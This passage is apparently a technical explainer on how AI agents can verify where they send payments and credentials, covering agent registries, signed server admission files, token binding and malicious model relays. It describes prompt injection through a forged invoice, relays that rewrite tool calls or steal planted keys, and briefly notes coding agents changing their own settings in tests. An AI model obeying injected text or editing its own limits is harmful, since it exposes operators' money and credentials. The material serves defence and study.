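If agents refuse to use services without a registry entry, whoever runs the registry can shut a company out of the market. A mistaken revocation of pay.example would stop payments for all its customers at once. Supporters of ANS reply that it builds on domains companies already own. In the June announcement, Wei Chen of the network company Infoblox said ANS has "no proprietary namespace and no gatekeeper". Under the draft, any organisation may run an authority.

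This is fair as far as names are concerned, because nobody needs a new company's permission to use a domain they already have. But someone still has to decide which authorities clients will accept, much as browser makers decide which CAs to trust. Courtney and colleagues leave the system of multiple authorities to future work, and the rules on fees, name disputes and control of the root CA to a later paper. A gatekeeper's power would depend on those rules.

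The alternative is to do without a central registry. In May, the Linux Foundation (2026) launched DNS-AID, originally developed by Infoblox, which publishes agents and MCP servers directly in DNS. (It is separate from AID.) No registry can then exclude anyone, but none has checked the service either. Courtney and colleagues present DNS-AID and ANS as complementary, with a client using DNS-AID to find where to connect and ANS to help decide whether to trust what it finds there.

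A basic entry in the MCP Registry is free if its name is based on a GitHub account, and costs no more than the domain if its name is based on one. The domain check can still be a problem for a small operator. For example, the registry requests the proof file from a server in Google's cloud, so a firewall that blocks cloud traffic will make the check fail.

ANS requires more work. Without special tools, a developer who makes a one-line fix would have to create a key, request a certificate, wait for the domain check and update the DNS records. The ANS software kit reduces this to one command, but the kit then handles the service's private keys, and Courtney and colleagues list a compromised kit among the risks.

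The draft describes possible scoring services that would give credit for a certificate with a verified company name, a Legal Entity Identifier and outside security audits. These cost money, so an honest developer working alone could score lower than a well-funded company with worse security. An operator can avoid this by ignoring the scores and using the registry only to check identity.

Lookups can also reveal a company's business relationships. If the host application looks up pay.example before every payment, the registry's operator learns when the company pays its suppliers. Courtney and colleagues leave search privacy to the directories built on ANS, and recommend methods that hide the query or the person asking. The draft also lets a service attach proof from the log to its own card, so the client doesn't have to contact the log.

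A simpler method is for the client to keep each entry until it expires. If entries last two weeks, the registry would receive about 26 lookups a year for pay.example, however many payments the company makes. A client could also download the whole registry. At one kilobyte per entry, the entries for all 67,057 MCP servers in Li and Gao's collection would take up about 67 megabytes, which a company could easily download every day.

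### How many services have signed entries

There are no good figures for how many live services publish signed entries. GoDaddy's public pages don't show how many agents are registered. For A2A, the evidence comes from small samples, such as a survey of 310 live Agent Cards.

Since the MCP Registry doesn't sign its entries and signing is optional in A2A, most services that agents call today probably have no signed entry. The purchasing agent's company can write its own signed entry for pay.example, using an address and keys it has confirmed through its existing contact at the firm rather than from an invoice. One person in the finance department could do this in an afternoon, but would have to repeat part of the work whenever the entry expired or pay.example changed its keys.

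## What should be checked at the moment of the request, and by what?

The finance department's signed entry for pay.example offers no protection until software compares it with a request that is about to be sent. By then the purchasing agent may have read a forged invoice, a few web pages and replies from several servers. Because all of that text influences what the model does next, the comparison has to run where the text can't affect it.

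### Why the model shouldn't decide

In Metere's threat model, the operator has to trust the host application and its list of keys, but not the model, because attackers may write part of what the model reads. Suppose the forged invoice has persuaded the model to pay through pay-portal.example. Asking the same model whether that address is legitimate doesn't help much, because the invoice is still in its context and the forger can include a sentence saying that the supplier changed payment providers in November. Ordinary code that compares the hostname with a stored value doesn't read the invoice, so the invoice's wording can't affect the result.

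There is still a good argument for leaving some of the judgement to the model, because code blocks only what somebody wrote a rule against. A model might detect that an invoice names a new portal and requires payment today, when the supplier's last 30 invoices all went through pay.example. Fixed lists also work badly for an agent that researches questions on the open web, since nobody can approve every site in advance.

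Models have done poorly in tests so far. Those in MalURLBench often accepted deceptive addresses. Metere cites another benchmark, Agent-Trust-Bench, in which models with a permissive persona completely failed to notice when a server changed a tool's definition after the first check. Models could spot a malicious tool that shared a legitimate tool's name, but this took a lot of reasoning and became much less reliable as the context filled up. The benchmark's developers contributed to Metere's paper, so the paper's account of these results isn't independent evidence. Newer models may well do better.

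Repeated attempts can fool even a model that catches most false endpoints. If it catches 95% of them and a forger sends 20 differently worded invoices, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming the attempts are independent. The true chance is probably lower, because a model that rejects one invoice will probably reject similar ones, but another attempt takes the forger almost no effort or money.

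A sensible compromise is to let a second model refuse requests but never approve ones that the host application's fixed rules reject. The application applies its rules first. The second model, which sees only the hostname, the supplier's name and the payment history, can then stop a request that the rules allowed. An attacker who fools this model still can't make the application send a request that the rules forbid, but might block some honest payments.

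### Where the code should run

The host application can enforce these rules on its own requests, but some traffic bypasses it. A local MCP server makes its own connections, and a coding agent that can run shell commands can contact any address.

An operator can cover these cases with an egress proxy, a server that all outgoing traffic must pass through and that blocks forbidden destinations. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends considering one for clients deployed on servers. Such a proxy usually sees the hostname but not the encrypted request, so it can't distinguish a payment from a change to a payee's bank details. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* describes a gateway that controls the tool calls themselves, with lists of allowed and forbidden tools, human approval and a rate limit for each agent.

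Dhamsania (2026) reports in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that Microsoft and the NSA both favour moving checks on identity and permissions into a layer in front of every server. This is more consistent than relying on each server's developer. But a gateway that reads tool calls has to decrypt them, so the company must trust it with everything they contain.

The component that runs the check should also attach the token, after the check succeeds. If the token sits in an environment variable that the agent's shell can read, the model can copy it into a request to any host, bypassing even a careful check inside create_payment.

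### Attested Tool-Server Admission

The most detailed design for such a check on MCP servers is Attested Tool-Server Admission (ATSA), which Metere published in May 2026. It began as a way to let an agent called Enclawed use Google's Gmail server without giving the model every tool on it. ATSA leaves MCP's messages unchanged and adds only a signed file that the host application checks.

Suppose pay.example offers its payment operations through an MCP server. Its file, at a fixed path on the same host, might look like this:

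```
{
  "v": 1,
  "id": "example.pay.payments",
  "publisher": "pay-example",
  "version": "2.3.1",
  "clearance": "confidential",
  "capabilities": ["mcp-server"],
  "signerKeyId": "pay-example-2026",
  "netAllowedHosts": ["pay.example"],
  "signature": "<signature over all the other fields>"
}
```

The clearance field gives the most sensitive level of data that the signer says the server may handle. In ATSA's default scheme, the levels are public (0), internal (1), confidential (2), restricted (3) and two higher ones. Hospitals, banks and governments can use their own names for the levels, because the software compares only the numbers. The check does not test how well the server protects data.

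The host application keeps a trust root, which lists public keys and the levels that each key's holder may vouch for. Here the company has confirmed pay.example's key through its contact there and approved it up to confidential. The file has room for only one signature, so the finance departments of pay.example's customers can't each sign it. Each customer instead approves the key by adding it to its own trust root.

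The application then makes eight checks in order and refuses the server at the first failure:

1. The file has the right format, and its capabilities include "mcp-server".
2. It contains a key ID and a signature.
3. The key ID matches a key in the trust root.
4. That key has not expired.
5. The trust root allows that key to vouch for the claimed level.
6. The signature matches the file's contents.
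7. The claimed level is at least as high as the application requires for this connection.
8. If the file lists permitted hosts, the server's hostname is among them.

The real pay.example passes all eight checks if the company requires the confidential level. Suppose the forger downloads the public file and puts an exact copy on pay-portal.example. The copy passes the first seven checks because it is identical to the original, including the signature. It fails the eighth because pay-portal.example is not on the list. If the forger adds that name, the contents no longer match the signature and the sixth check fails.

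The protection against copying depends entirely on an optional field, netAllowedHosts. If pay.example had left it out, the copy on pay-portal.example would pass. Metere recommends including the field, and relies on mutual TLS inside a private network for files without it. The purchasing agent doesn't have that protection when it calls a public service. One of ATSA's official test cases requires a verifier to accept a file with an empty host list. A company that pays suppliers should refuse such files, even though its verifier would then fail that test case.

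The order of the checks seems to matter little, although Metere calls it relevant to security. A file has to pass all eight, and the checks change nothing except the log, so the same files would fail in any order. Only the reason that the application records would change.

### The locked trust root, the tool list and the log

An attacker who can't forge a signature might try to add their own key to the trust root. ATSA's software therefore locks the trust root at startup and raises an error if anything tries to change it later. This stops a manipulated agent from adding a key while the program is running. But if the application loads its keys from a file the agent can edit, the agent can add the attacker's key there, and the software will trust it after the next restart.

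For each admitted server, the operator lists the allowed tools, and the application refuses any other tool before contacting the network, even if the server advertises it. For example, the company could allow create_payment but not change_payee. The application also repeats the check on the server at each tool call instead of relying on the result from the first connection. These checks don't restrict what the model puts into an allowed call, so a manipulated model could still use create_payment to pay the wrong supplier.

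The application writes its decisions to a log in which each entry depends on a hash of the one before, so deleting or altering an old entry breaks the chain. Someone who can rewrite the whole log could recompute the later hashes, so the company should regularly store the latest hash elsewhere. ATSA defines four kinds of log entry: a server allowed, a server refused, a warning about a server, and a tool refused. None records which tool a successful call used, so the company would need a separate record of the payments the agent made.

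### What the tests showed

Metere reports that ATSA and its Gmail connection passed all 48 tests, including 20 adversarial ones. In the adversarial tests, the software refused 31 altered tool names, such as an allowed name followed by a second command, and 12 invalid files, each at the expected check. It accepted both valid files.

In a larger test, the language model llama3.2 generated 47,945 tool names, 27,025 of them distinct, meant to get past the list. The software refused them all without sending anything over the network. It also refused all 14,378 distinct forged files.

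These numbers are less impressive than they sound, because the software accepts a tool name only if it exactly matches one on the list, and the model had no private key with which to sign its forgeries. Testing 27,025 names doesn't support the claim that "an attack succeeds less than once in 27,000 tries", because an attacker doesn't draw names at random. The campaign is useful for finding programming mistakes. If the code removed spaces or ignored capital letters before comparing names, some of these inputs would probably have exposed it. But a few dozen well-chosen names would be enough to check for most such mistakes.

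The more important result came from the smaller set of adversarial tests, which showed that an earlier version of the software didn't enforce the signed list of hosts. A genuine file copied to another server would have passed, so Metere added the eighth check. The 14,378 forgeries could hardly have revealed this flaw, because exploiting it requires a file with a genuine signature.

Metere also tested the software with Google's live Gmail server. The software let the model use an allowed tool and refused another before any network call. But Google publishes no ATSA file, so this test covered only the tool list, not the eight checks.

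### Servers without a file, and ATSA's status

ATSA has a bypass for servers like Google's. The operator installs a signed extension, called a bridge, that contains the server's address and allowed tools, and the application accepts this in place of the server's own file. Metere acknowledges that public MCP servers don't publish such files today, so the bypass is the normal route for any outside service. The bypass is reasonable because someone still has to approve the server deliberately, but the approval depends on a local list and an ordinary web certificate, and the server signs nothing.

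More servers might publish the file if it became part of MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter* listed ATSA as a draft on the security group's agenda in June 2026. According to Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*, a draft has a sponsor and is under informal review. In late November, ATSA was not on the index of accepted and finished proposals (Model Context Protocol).

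It seems unlikely to make the next release, on 30 March 2027. The maintainers' roadmap of 16 November doesn't list server attestation as a priority, and proposals outside the priorities face a longer queue and need a stronger justification. Older proposals also need a working group or the core maintainers to sponsor them before their next formal review (Model Context Protocol). The idea hasn't been abandoned, though, because the security group still counts attestation and admission as part of its work.

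### What can undo a correct check

Even if pay.example passes the check, the request may end up somewhere else, because the server can redirect it to another address and many HTTP libraries follow redirects automatically. For some kinds of redirect, the library sends the whole request again, including the invoice details. Common libraries remove the standard Authorization header when the hostname changes, but they often keep a custom one such as X-API-Key. pay.example could cause this by accident if one of its pages redirects to any address a visitor supplies. Model Context Protocol guidance suggests turning off automatic redirects and checking each new address separately. That advice concerns the addresses a client fetches while obtaining a token, but applies equally well to payments.

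A hostname can also resolve to a different machine after the check. *MCP Security Considerations* (Syed, 2026) describes a hostname that points to a public address when the software checks it and to an internal one when the software connects. The usual target is 169.254.169.254, where many cloud providers serve login credentials to their customers' machines. The software can prevent this by looking up the hostname once, checking the resulting address, and connecting to that same address.

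This trick works much better against lists of forbidden addresses than against lists of approved hostnames, because an attacker's machine would still fail the certificate check for pay.example. Requiring HTTPS also blocks most attempts to reach internal services, which don't have a certificate for the attacker's domain.

If an application checks a server on Monday and stores the approval for a week, it will keep sending tokens there after the operator withdraws approval on Tuesday. MCP's July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol, which makes it harder to justify checking only at the start of a session. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that security software must now inspect every call. Dhamsania also warns against loading credentials once at startup, because nobody can meaningfully revoke a token that sits in a running program's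 memory.

ATSA has a more basic gap, since its file has no expiry date and can't be revoked. An expiry date for the signer's key is optional. The file also lists hosts but not their TLS keys. Someone who buys pay.example after the registration lapses could publish a saved copy of the old file and pass all eight checks, possibly for years. A signed registry entry that includes the server's keys and expires after two weeks would stop this.

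If someone steals the signer's key, the operator has to remove it from the trust root and restart every running copy of the software, because the software locks the trust root at startup. Removing the key also disables every other server whose file relied on it. Metere lists expiry dates for the files and online revocation of signers' keys as future work.

Finally, a check may detect the problem without blocking the connection. ATSA's strict edition refuses a server that fails, while its open edition records a warning and connects anyway. Warnings are useful for a few weeks before the operator turns on enforcement, because they show which honest servers would fail. But the purchasing agent sends its token in the first request, so a warning read the next morning comes too late to protect it. The company should set an end date for the warning-only trial and exclude any tool that can spend money.

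### Refusing or proceeding without evidence

A check can also produce no answer because a registry is down, a file doesn't load or a clock is wrong. Software that refuses in this situation fails closed, and software that proceeds fails open. Suppose p is the chance that missing evidence is the result of an attack, L is the loss from sending to an attacker, and C is the cost of refusing an honest request. Refusing is better on average if

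p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L).

If a stolen token could cost the company $50,000 and a delayed payment costs $25 in staff time, the threshold is 25 / 50,025, or about 0.05%, so the company should refuse to send the request if more than about one in 2,000 failed checks is an attack. For an agent that alerts an engineer to a failing pump without sending credentials, a delayed alert could easily cost more than a misdirected one (C larger than L), and it would make sense to send the alert even if the check fails.

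The formula leaves out the attacker's response. If the application proceeds when the evidence is missing, attackers have a reason to block it, which is often much easier than forging it, so p rises. Failing open is therefore more dangerous than past outages would suggest. Failing closed lets attackers stop the company's payments, but the company will notice and can pay the supplier by hand.

Where the evidence is stored also matters. ATSA's file is on the same host as the service, so if the host is down, the payment would have failed even without the check. A separate registry adds a point of failure, but a client can keep using a cached entry until it expires.

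MCP's rules differ on whether a client should proceed when evidence is missing. Before asking a user for authorization, the client must confirm that the service issuing the token supports PKCE, a safeguard that makes a stolen authorization code useless to anyone but the client that requested it. If the issuer doesn't declare support, the client must refuse to proceed (Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026)). But if the issuer neither includes its name in its response nor declares that it will, the client proceeds (Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026)). The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a future revision, so the second rule is probably meant to accommodate issuers that don't yet include it.

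The purchasing agent should stop if it can't write its log entry. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, describes a proposal for MCP interceptors (code that inspects messages in transit) in which a logging failure must never make a tool call fail. That rule is sensible for performance statistics, but for payments it would let an attacker who can overload the log act without leaving a record.

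### Limiting the loss from a wrong send

Any check can fail, so the company should also bind its tokens to one recipient or to the sender's private key, which makes them less useful to a thief.

Dhamsania recounts that MCP launched in November 2024 without authorization rules and that each of its four revisions since has changed how it handles authorization. The March 2025 revision added a framework based on OAuth. Since June 2025, a client requesting a token has had to name the server it intends to use it with. The current rules in Model Context Protocol require the client to do this both when it asks for the user's authorization and when it requests the token. The name is a web address and can include a path to distinguish servers that share a hostname. The server must reject tokens issued for other servers and must not pass a client's token on to another service.

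To see why the name matters, suppose the agent connects to an MCP server that the forger runs at pay-portal.example. The server requires a token and refers the agent to the token issuer that pay.example uses. The employee sees a genuine login page and approves the request. If the issuer checks the field that names the server the token is for, it should refuse, because it doesn't serve pay-portal.example. If the issuer ignores that field, it may issue a token that works at pay.example, which the agent then sends to the forger.

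*OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness and Hanson, 2026) proposes that the issuer of an access token send back the name of the service for which the token is valid. A client that asked for a token for one server and got one for another could then detect the mistake and discard the token before sending it anywhere.

The July 2026 revision addresses a related attack, in which a client uses several issuers and an attacker who controls one of them tries to obtain an authorization code that came from an honest one. The client must now record the issuer's exact name before opening the login page. If the response contains a name, the client compares the two character by character and stops before sending the code if they differ. It must also tie its stored credentials to the issuer that provided them (Model Context Protocol).

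These rules apply only if a server uses MCP's authorization system, which is optional. Local servers take their credentials from the environment instead, and an API key pasted into a settings file isn't tied to an intended recipient. Compliance also seems patchy, since WorkOS (2026) describes naming the server and the server's own check as "still widely omitted", though it gives no figures and sells products that handle this.

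If the agent sends the wrong host a token it already holds for pay.example, only binding the token to its sender helps. *OAuth DPoP* (Fett, 2023) describes a standard way to do this, called Demonstrating Proof of Possession. The client creates a key pair, and the issuer ties the token to the public key. With each request, the client sends a short statement containing the request's method and address, the time and a random identifier, signed with its private key.

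If the agent sends its token to pay-portal.example, the forger receives a statement signed for that address. The real pay.example will refuse the statement because the address is wrong. The forger can't sign a new one but still gets the invoice details.

This protection is weaker if the attacker has a false certificate for pay.example itself, as in the attack on KLAYswap's users. The agent then signs a statement for the correct address, and the attacker can forward it to the real service within the few minutes it remains valid. The signature doesn't cover the body of the request, so the attacker could change the payee before forwarding it. The real service can reject reused statements, but it hasn't received this one before.

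MCP doesn't yet require any of this, and its clients send ordinary bearer tokens. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Roadmap* includes plans to finalise support for proof of possession and promote its adoption. Until then, the company can ask pay.example for a short-lived token that can pay only suppliers already on file, which may reduce the loss more than either kind of binding.

### Is a hostname allowlist enough?

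Someone who runs ordinary business software might find most of this excessive. The purchasing agent needs one payment service, so its host application could store the name pay.example, refuse every other hostname, turn off redirects and leave the remaining checks to TLS. This takes a few lines of code, needs no cooperation from pay.example, and already defeats the forged invoice.

ATSA offers some support for this view. The application calls a server only if the operator has already entered its address locally, so every ATSA installation contains an allowlist, and the signed file adds another check. The table compares a plain list of hostnames with an ATSA installation in which every file names its permitted hosts.

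| Situation | Hostname allowlist over TLS | ATSA |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice names pay-portal.example | Refused | Refused |
| The model invents a hostname | Refused | Refused |
| An attacker adds pay-portal.example to the local list | Accepted | Refused, because no trusted key has signed a file for that host |
| An attacker has a false certificate for pay.example | Accepted | Accepted, if the attacker copies the real file |
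| Someone buys pay.example after it lapses | Accepted | Accepted with a saved copy of the file, until the signer's key expires |
| The model asks for change_payee at pay.example | Accepted | Refused by the tool list |

The signed file changes the result only in the third row. That row matters for coding agents, which have changed their own settings in tests, but storing the list where the agent can't write to it achieves the same result more simply. The tool list is valuable, but it doesn't need a signed file either. In the two rows where both designs accept the attacker, the operator can fix the problem by adding a pinned key to either design.

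For one company with a few services, an allowlist that the agent can't edit, combined with a tool list and ordinary TLS, achieves most of what ATSA does. Signed files make more sense when the people who assess servers are not the people who run the agents. For example, a hospital group might have a central security team and dozens of clinics with their own agents. The team could sign files for the group's internal servers, each with a level for patient data. If a clinic entered the wrong address, the request would be refused before any patient data was sent. The group could also send every clinic the same list through its existing device management, but then each clinic would have to keep its copy up to date and avoid adding to it.

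## What if the request passes through a relay the user has chosen?

An allowlist can't protect the purchasing agent from a company that its operator has put on the list. Many operators list a relay, which forwards the agent's requests to a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Relays, also called routers or gateways, offer one key and one bill for many models, and can switch providers when one fails. Some are cheaper than the providers, and some work in countries that the providers don't serve. An operator can start using one just by changing the model's address in the host application's settings.

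### Two secure connections with a gap between them

Suppose the company has chosen a relay at relay.example. The host application connects to it, checks its certificate and sends the model's whole context, including the invoice and the supplier's bank details. The relay decrypts this, picks a provider, opens a second TLS connection and forwards the request with its own provider key. The reply comes back the same way. Both certificate checks succeed, but the relay holds the request and the reply in plain text between the two connections and can copy or change them.

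The model might then output a call to create_payment with the supplier's account number, and the relay might replace that number with another. Like a false model endpoint, the relay doesn't need the payment token, because the host application attaches it. Every check on pay.example passes, since the request goes to the right place. The relay can also hide the change from the model, because the payment result returns through the same relay.

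Pinning relay.example's key only confirms that the agent has reached the relay it chose. That relay may forward requests to another relay. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes a developer who buys access from a reseller, which uses a larger reseller. The larger reseller uses the commercial relay OpenRouter, which contacts the company running the model. Each intermediary can read and change the traffic, and the developer sees only the first.

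A company can run its own relay, but then it has to keep the software secure. LiteLLM, a popular program for this, had a flaw that let any logged-in user make the relay send its provider keys to a server of their choice. Crosley reports that the developers fixed it in August 2026.

Most agents can use a relay. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter. A custom model address made sense for 25 of them, and 23 of those accepted one or let users supply their own key. The share among all agents may be lower, because OpenRouter is itself a relay and applications popular there are bound to support relays.

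### What 428 relays did

The best evidence on how relays behave comes from Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 relays from Shopify-hosted shops and from sellers on Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese online marketplaces, and collected 400 free relays from public online communities.

The researchers opened an account with each relay and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where harmful commands can do little damage. The agent worked on realistic tasks that involved shell commands, software installation and file changes. The researchers executed every tool call they received and watched for unexpected connections, file changes and processes. A second agent then reviewed the suspicious cases. The researchers counted a relay as injecting malicious code only if it had changed a tool call into a command or software package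 that an attacker controlled.

One of the 28 paid relays and 8 of the 400 free ones did this. Two of the free relays hid it. One started only after 50 requests, and the other changed only sessions that ran commands without asking a person and worked on projects written in Rust or Go. A company that tested either relay with a few requests would probably have found nothing wrong.

The researchers also planted canary credentials, which are working keys that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use reveals a theft. They sent Amazon cloud keys through the relays, and someone used the keys sent through 17 of the free ones. One free relay emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet that held less than $50.

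These counts are probably too low for the relays in the sample. A relay may have had other triggers that the tests never set off, and a thief who copied a key without using it would have left no trace. The counts also don't always show who was responsible. If a relay forwarded its traffic to other relays, one of those could have stolen the key instead.

The results provide little evidence about large commercial gateways. Crosley notes that most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, that two open-source programs accounted for most of the free relays, and that the study left out enterprise and invitation-only services. The rate for cheap paid relays is also uncertain because it is based on only one relay in 28. Even if the sample had been random, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.1% and 18%.

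In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays as decoys. Other people found them and sent about two billion tokens through them (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The traffic included 440 Codex sessions and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval. All 440 could be used to run commands on the user's side, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. The users had presumably chosen some other relay and had no way of knowing that their requests also passed through a stranger's server.

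### Altered replies that pass the tests

Luo and colleagues tested whether a developer would notice if a relay changed an agent's code. They ran a relay that weakened the code's security but was meant to keep the code working. They used real bugs from Django, a framework for building websites, in the coding benchmark SWE-bench. Each patch had to pass the public tests, which a developer would see, and a hidden security test.

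The altered patches failed the hidden security test in 69.0% of runs, compared with 10.5% when the relay was honest. They passed the public tests in 51.7% of runs, compared with roughly 60% for honest ones. Luo and colleagues summarise this as defeating the security test in 69.0% of cases with the public tests still passing, which is misleading because some of the insecure patches also failed the public tests. The two rates imply that between 20.7% and 51.7% of runs produced an insecure patch that passed the public tests. Even the lower figure is a lot of insecure code to approve, though the test covered only 12 bugs and five models.

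The result was clearer on APPS, a set of smaller programming problems, where 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakness. In another case, the relay changed one line of a patch in Claude Code. All the unit tests passed, but the website would again have run scripts an attacker had placed in its pages.

These figures measure what a malicious relay could do, not how many relays do it. They aren't very surprising, since functional tests rarely check security and the agent has nothing to compare the reply with. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. Without added safeguards, these coding agents stopped none of the altered replies in the tests.

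Added safeguards on the user's side help somewhat. Fu and colleagues tried a list of allowed commands and a review by a second model, but neither fully prevented the attacks. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that blocked downloads and installations from unapproved sources. It stopped every altered command in an artificial test and wrongly blocked 1.0% of harmless ones, but an attacker who knew about the filter got past it every time. All these safeguards check whether a command looks dangerous, so they may miss a changed account number or a slightly weaker line of code, which looks ordinary.

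### What later audits found

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *What the Middleman Delivers*. They tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and confirmed no malicious additions in 3,332 replies to ordinary questions about code and software setup.

This is consistent with the earlier study, in which about 2.1% of the relays injected code. At that rate, Wu and colleagues would have had about a 65% chance (0.979²⁰) of finding none among their 20 relays. They also sampled a different market, because they required an English interface and payment by card or PayPal. Their tests included no credentials or long sessions, so they would have missed a relay that waited for either before attacking.

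They did find other problems. Four relays returned tool calls even though the request had turned tools off, which the official services never did. It is unclear whether the relays added these calls or the models behind them ignored the setting. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens per request than the official service for identical text. These relays may have added hidden instructions or just inflated the count. At one of the five, the account balance confirmed that the customer paid for the extra tokens.

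Some relays may also supply a cheaper model than the one the customer asked for. Wu and colleagues compared relays' answers with those of the official models and flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price, and two of the other ten. With so few relays, this difference could be chance (p = 0.07). A flag doesn't prove substitution, because hidden instructions can change answers too. *AgentProv* (2026) adds that such audits work badly for agents, since many services discard the model's text when it calls a tool, and proposes testing how the model uses tools instead.

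Audits can help a company avoid a bad relay, but they don't authenticate the next reply. When Wu and colleagues repeated their tests 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 combinations of relay and model had gained or lost a flag. To detect a changed account number before paying, the host application needs evidence about the reply itself.

### sign-c: the provider signs what the agent will execute

Luo and colleagues propose that the model provider sign the part of each reply that the agent acts on. Their design, sign-c, needs a small program next to the agent, called a shim, and a signing gateway at the provider. The relay stays in the middle and needs no changes. For the purchasing agent it would work like this:

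1. The shim signs the request and sends it through the relay.
2. The provider's gateway checks that signature and passes the request to the model, which outputs a call to create_payment.
3. The gateway extracts the name, identifier and arguments of each tool call, in order, along with the reason the model stopped. It rewrites these in one exact form and hashes them.
4. The gateway signs that hash together with a hash of the request, a session number and a turn number.
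5. The relay forwards the reply and the signature.
6. The shim recomputes the hashes from the request it sent and the reply it received. It lets the agent act only if they match the signature.

In symbols, the gateway signs

b = ( session, turn, H(request), H(tool calls and stopping reason) )

where H is a hash function applied to the exact form. If the relay changes the account number, the last hash changes and the shim refuses the call. If the relay sends an old payment call again, the turn number is wrong. The relay may still reorder JSON fields or change the spacing, as relays often do for harmless reasons, because the exact form comes out the same.

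A relay could instead delete the signature and falsely report that the provider doesn't sign its replies. The shim therefore needs two things in advance, a rule that this provider's replies must be signed and the key to check them with. It can fetch both directly from the provider's website. If all the company's traffic has to pass through the relay, both must come with the shim's installation files, which the company must not get from the relay.

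Signing alone doesn't hide anything from the relay. sign-c has an optional encryption layer that encrypts everything except what the relay needs for forwarding, such as the model's name. Without this layer, the relay can read the invoice. It can also change any text that isn't a tool call, such as the agent's closing message to the employee, because the signature doesn't cover that text.

In tests, sign-c rejected every altered reply and accepted all 694 unaltered replies in one benchmark. It added about 3 milliseconds per call, or 0.0167% of a typical 17.8-second model response, and that delay would hardly matter even with a faster model. The perfect acceptance rate is less certain to hold elsewhere, because the tests covered only reordered fields and changed spacing on one relay program. They didn't cover relays that reassemble streamed replies or convert one provider's format into another's.

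The main obstacle is that the provider has to take part. A provider can adopt sign-c without waiting for its competitors, but a user who installs the shim gains nothing until their provider signs. Luo and colleagues write that a single provider or user could adopt sign-c in isolation, which holds only for the provider. In their tests, they ran the signing gateway themselves.

### AEX: a signature over the request and the whole reply

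In *AEX*, Guan (2026) proposes a signature that covers more of the exchange. The client marks its request as needing an attestation, includes a random value, and chooses whether the signature should cover the whole request or only certain fields. The signer, usually the provider, hashes the covered part of the request and the complete reply, including the prose, and signs both hashes together. The client recomputes the hashes to check the signature. A valid signature shows that the signer tied this reply to this request, so a relay can't secretly add instructions to the covered part or substitute a reply to a different request.

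Many models stream their replies, sending a few words at a time. AEX protects a stream by linking the hashes of its pieces:

chain₀ = H(request hash)

chainᵢ = H( chainᵢ₋₁, H(i, pieceᵢ) )

Each step combines the previous result with the next piece and its position. If a relay removes the third of five pieces, the client counts the fourth as the third, so its final value doesn't match the one the provider signed. If the final signature is missing, the client knows that someone cut the stream short.

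However, a signature at the end of the stream comes too late if the agent has already acted on a tool call. AEX lets the provider add signed checkpoints during the stream, each confirming everything up to that point. The host application should hold back a payment until a checkpoint or the final signature covers the tool call that requests it.

Some relays change replies for good reasons, such as removing personal data. Under AEX, a relay can declare such a change by signing a receipt with hashes of the reply before and after the change. The client checks that the receipts form an unbroken chain from the provider's original reply to the one it received. Checkpoints don't work in this mode, so the client has to wait for the end of the stream.

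The receipts show who changed the reply, but not whether the change was harmless, and the client may never see the original. If the company has told its software to accept any change signed by relay.example, the relay can replace the account number and sign a receipt for the change. The host application should therefore accept no declared changes for tool calls that spend money.

AEX also lets the relay read everything. Its signature doesn't prove which model produced the reply or that the provider added no hidden instructions, because a dishonest signer can sign anything. The client has to reject unsigned replies itself, because a relay could delete both the signature and the request for one.

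So far, Guan has tested AEX only with a simulated provider on one computer. Verification typically took about 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, which suggests that speed won't be a problem. The test didn't measure how often real relays would break honest signatures by making small undeclared changes, such as merging two pieces of a stream.

### Remote attestation and enclaves

Both designs depend on the provider. A relay's operator could instead prove to customers that the relay runs software which can't read out or alter their traffic. This requires an enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's owner can't look inside it or change what it runs. The customer checks the enclave through remote attestation, in which the platform signs a document containing the customer's random number and a hash of the loaded software.

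The hash is called the measurement. The customer needs to know the correct value beforehand, and usually gets it by building the published source code and measuring the result. The signing key traces back to the platform's maker, and the relay's operator doesn't have it, so the operator can't pass off another program as the published one.

The signed document also has to be tied to the customer's connection. Otherwise the operator could run a genuine enclave and show customers its valid signed document while handling their traffic on an ordinary server. To prevent this, the enclave creates its own TLS key and puts a hash of its certificate into the signed document. The customer checks this hash against the certificate on the live connection. If they match, the encrypted connection ends inside the enclave, and the operator's ordinary server can only pass along data it can't read.

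### AEGIS: a relay that proves what it runs

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a relay called AEGIS on this principle in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*. Only the part that handles requests and replies runs in the enclave. Customer accounts, billing and the choice of provider account stay on the operator's ordinary server.

A small program beside the agent, called a sidecar, fetches the enclave's signed document. It checks the signature, the measurement, the random number and the certificate, and confirms that the enclave wasn't started in debugging mode, which would expose its contents. It sends the request only if every check passes. This is full endpoint attestation because the check happens before the invoice leaves the company.

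The program inside the enclave queries the operator's server for the provider and account to use. The server can return only a name from a fixed list. The addresses behind those names are part of the measured software, so the operator can't redirect the request to their own machine or an unknown reseller. The enclave then connects to the provider, forwards the request body unchanged and returns the reply byte for byte. A streamed reply has the same protection from its first word, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a signature at the end.

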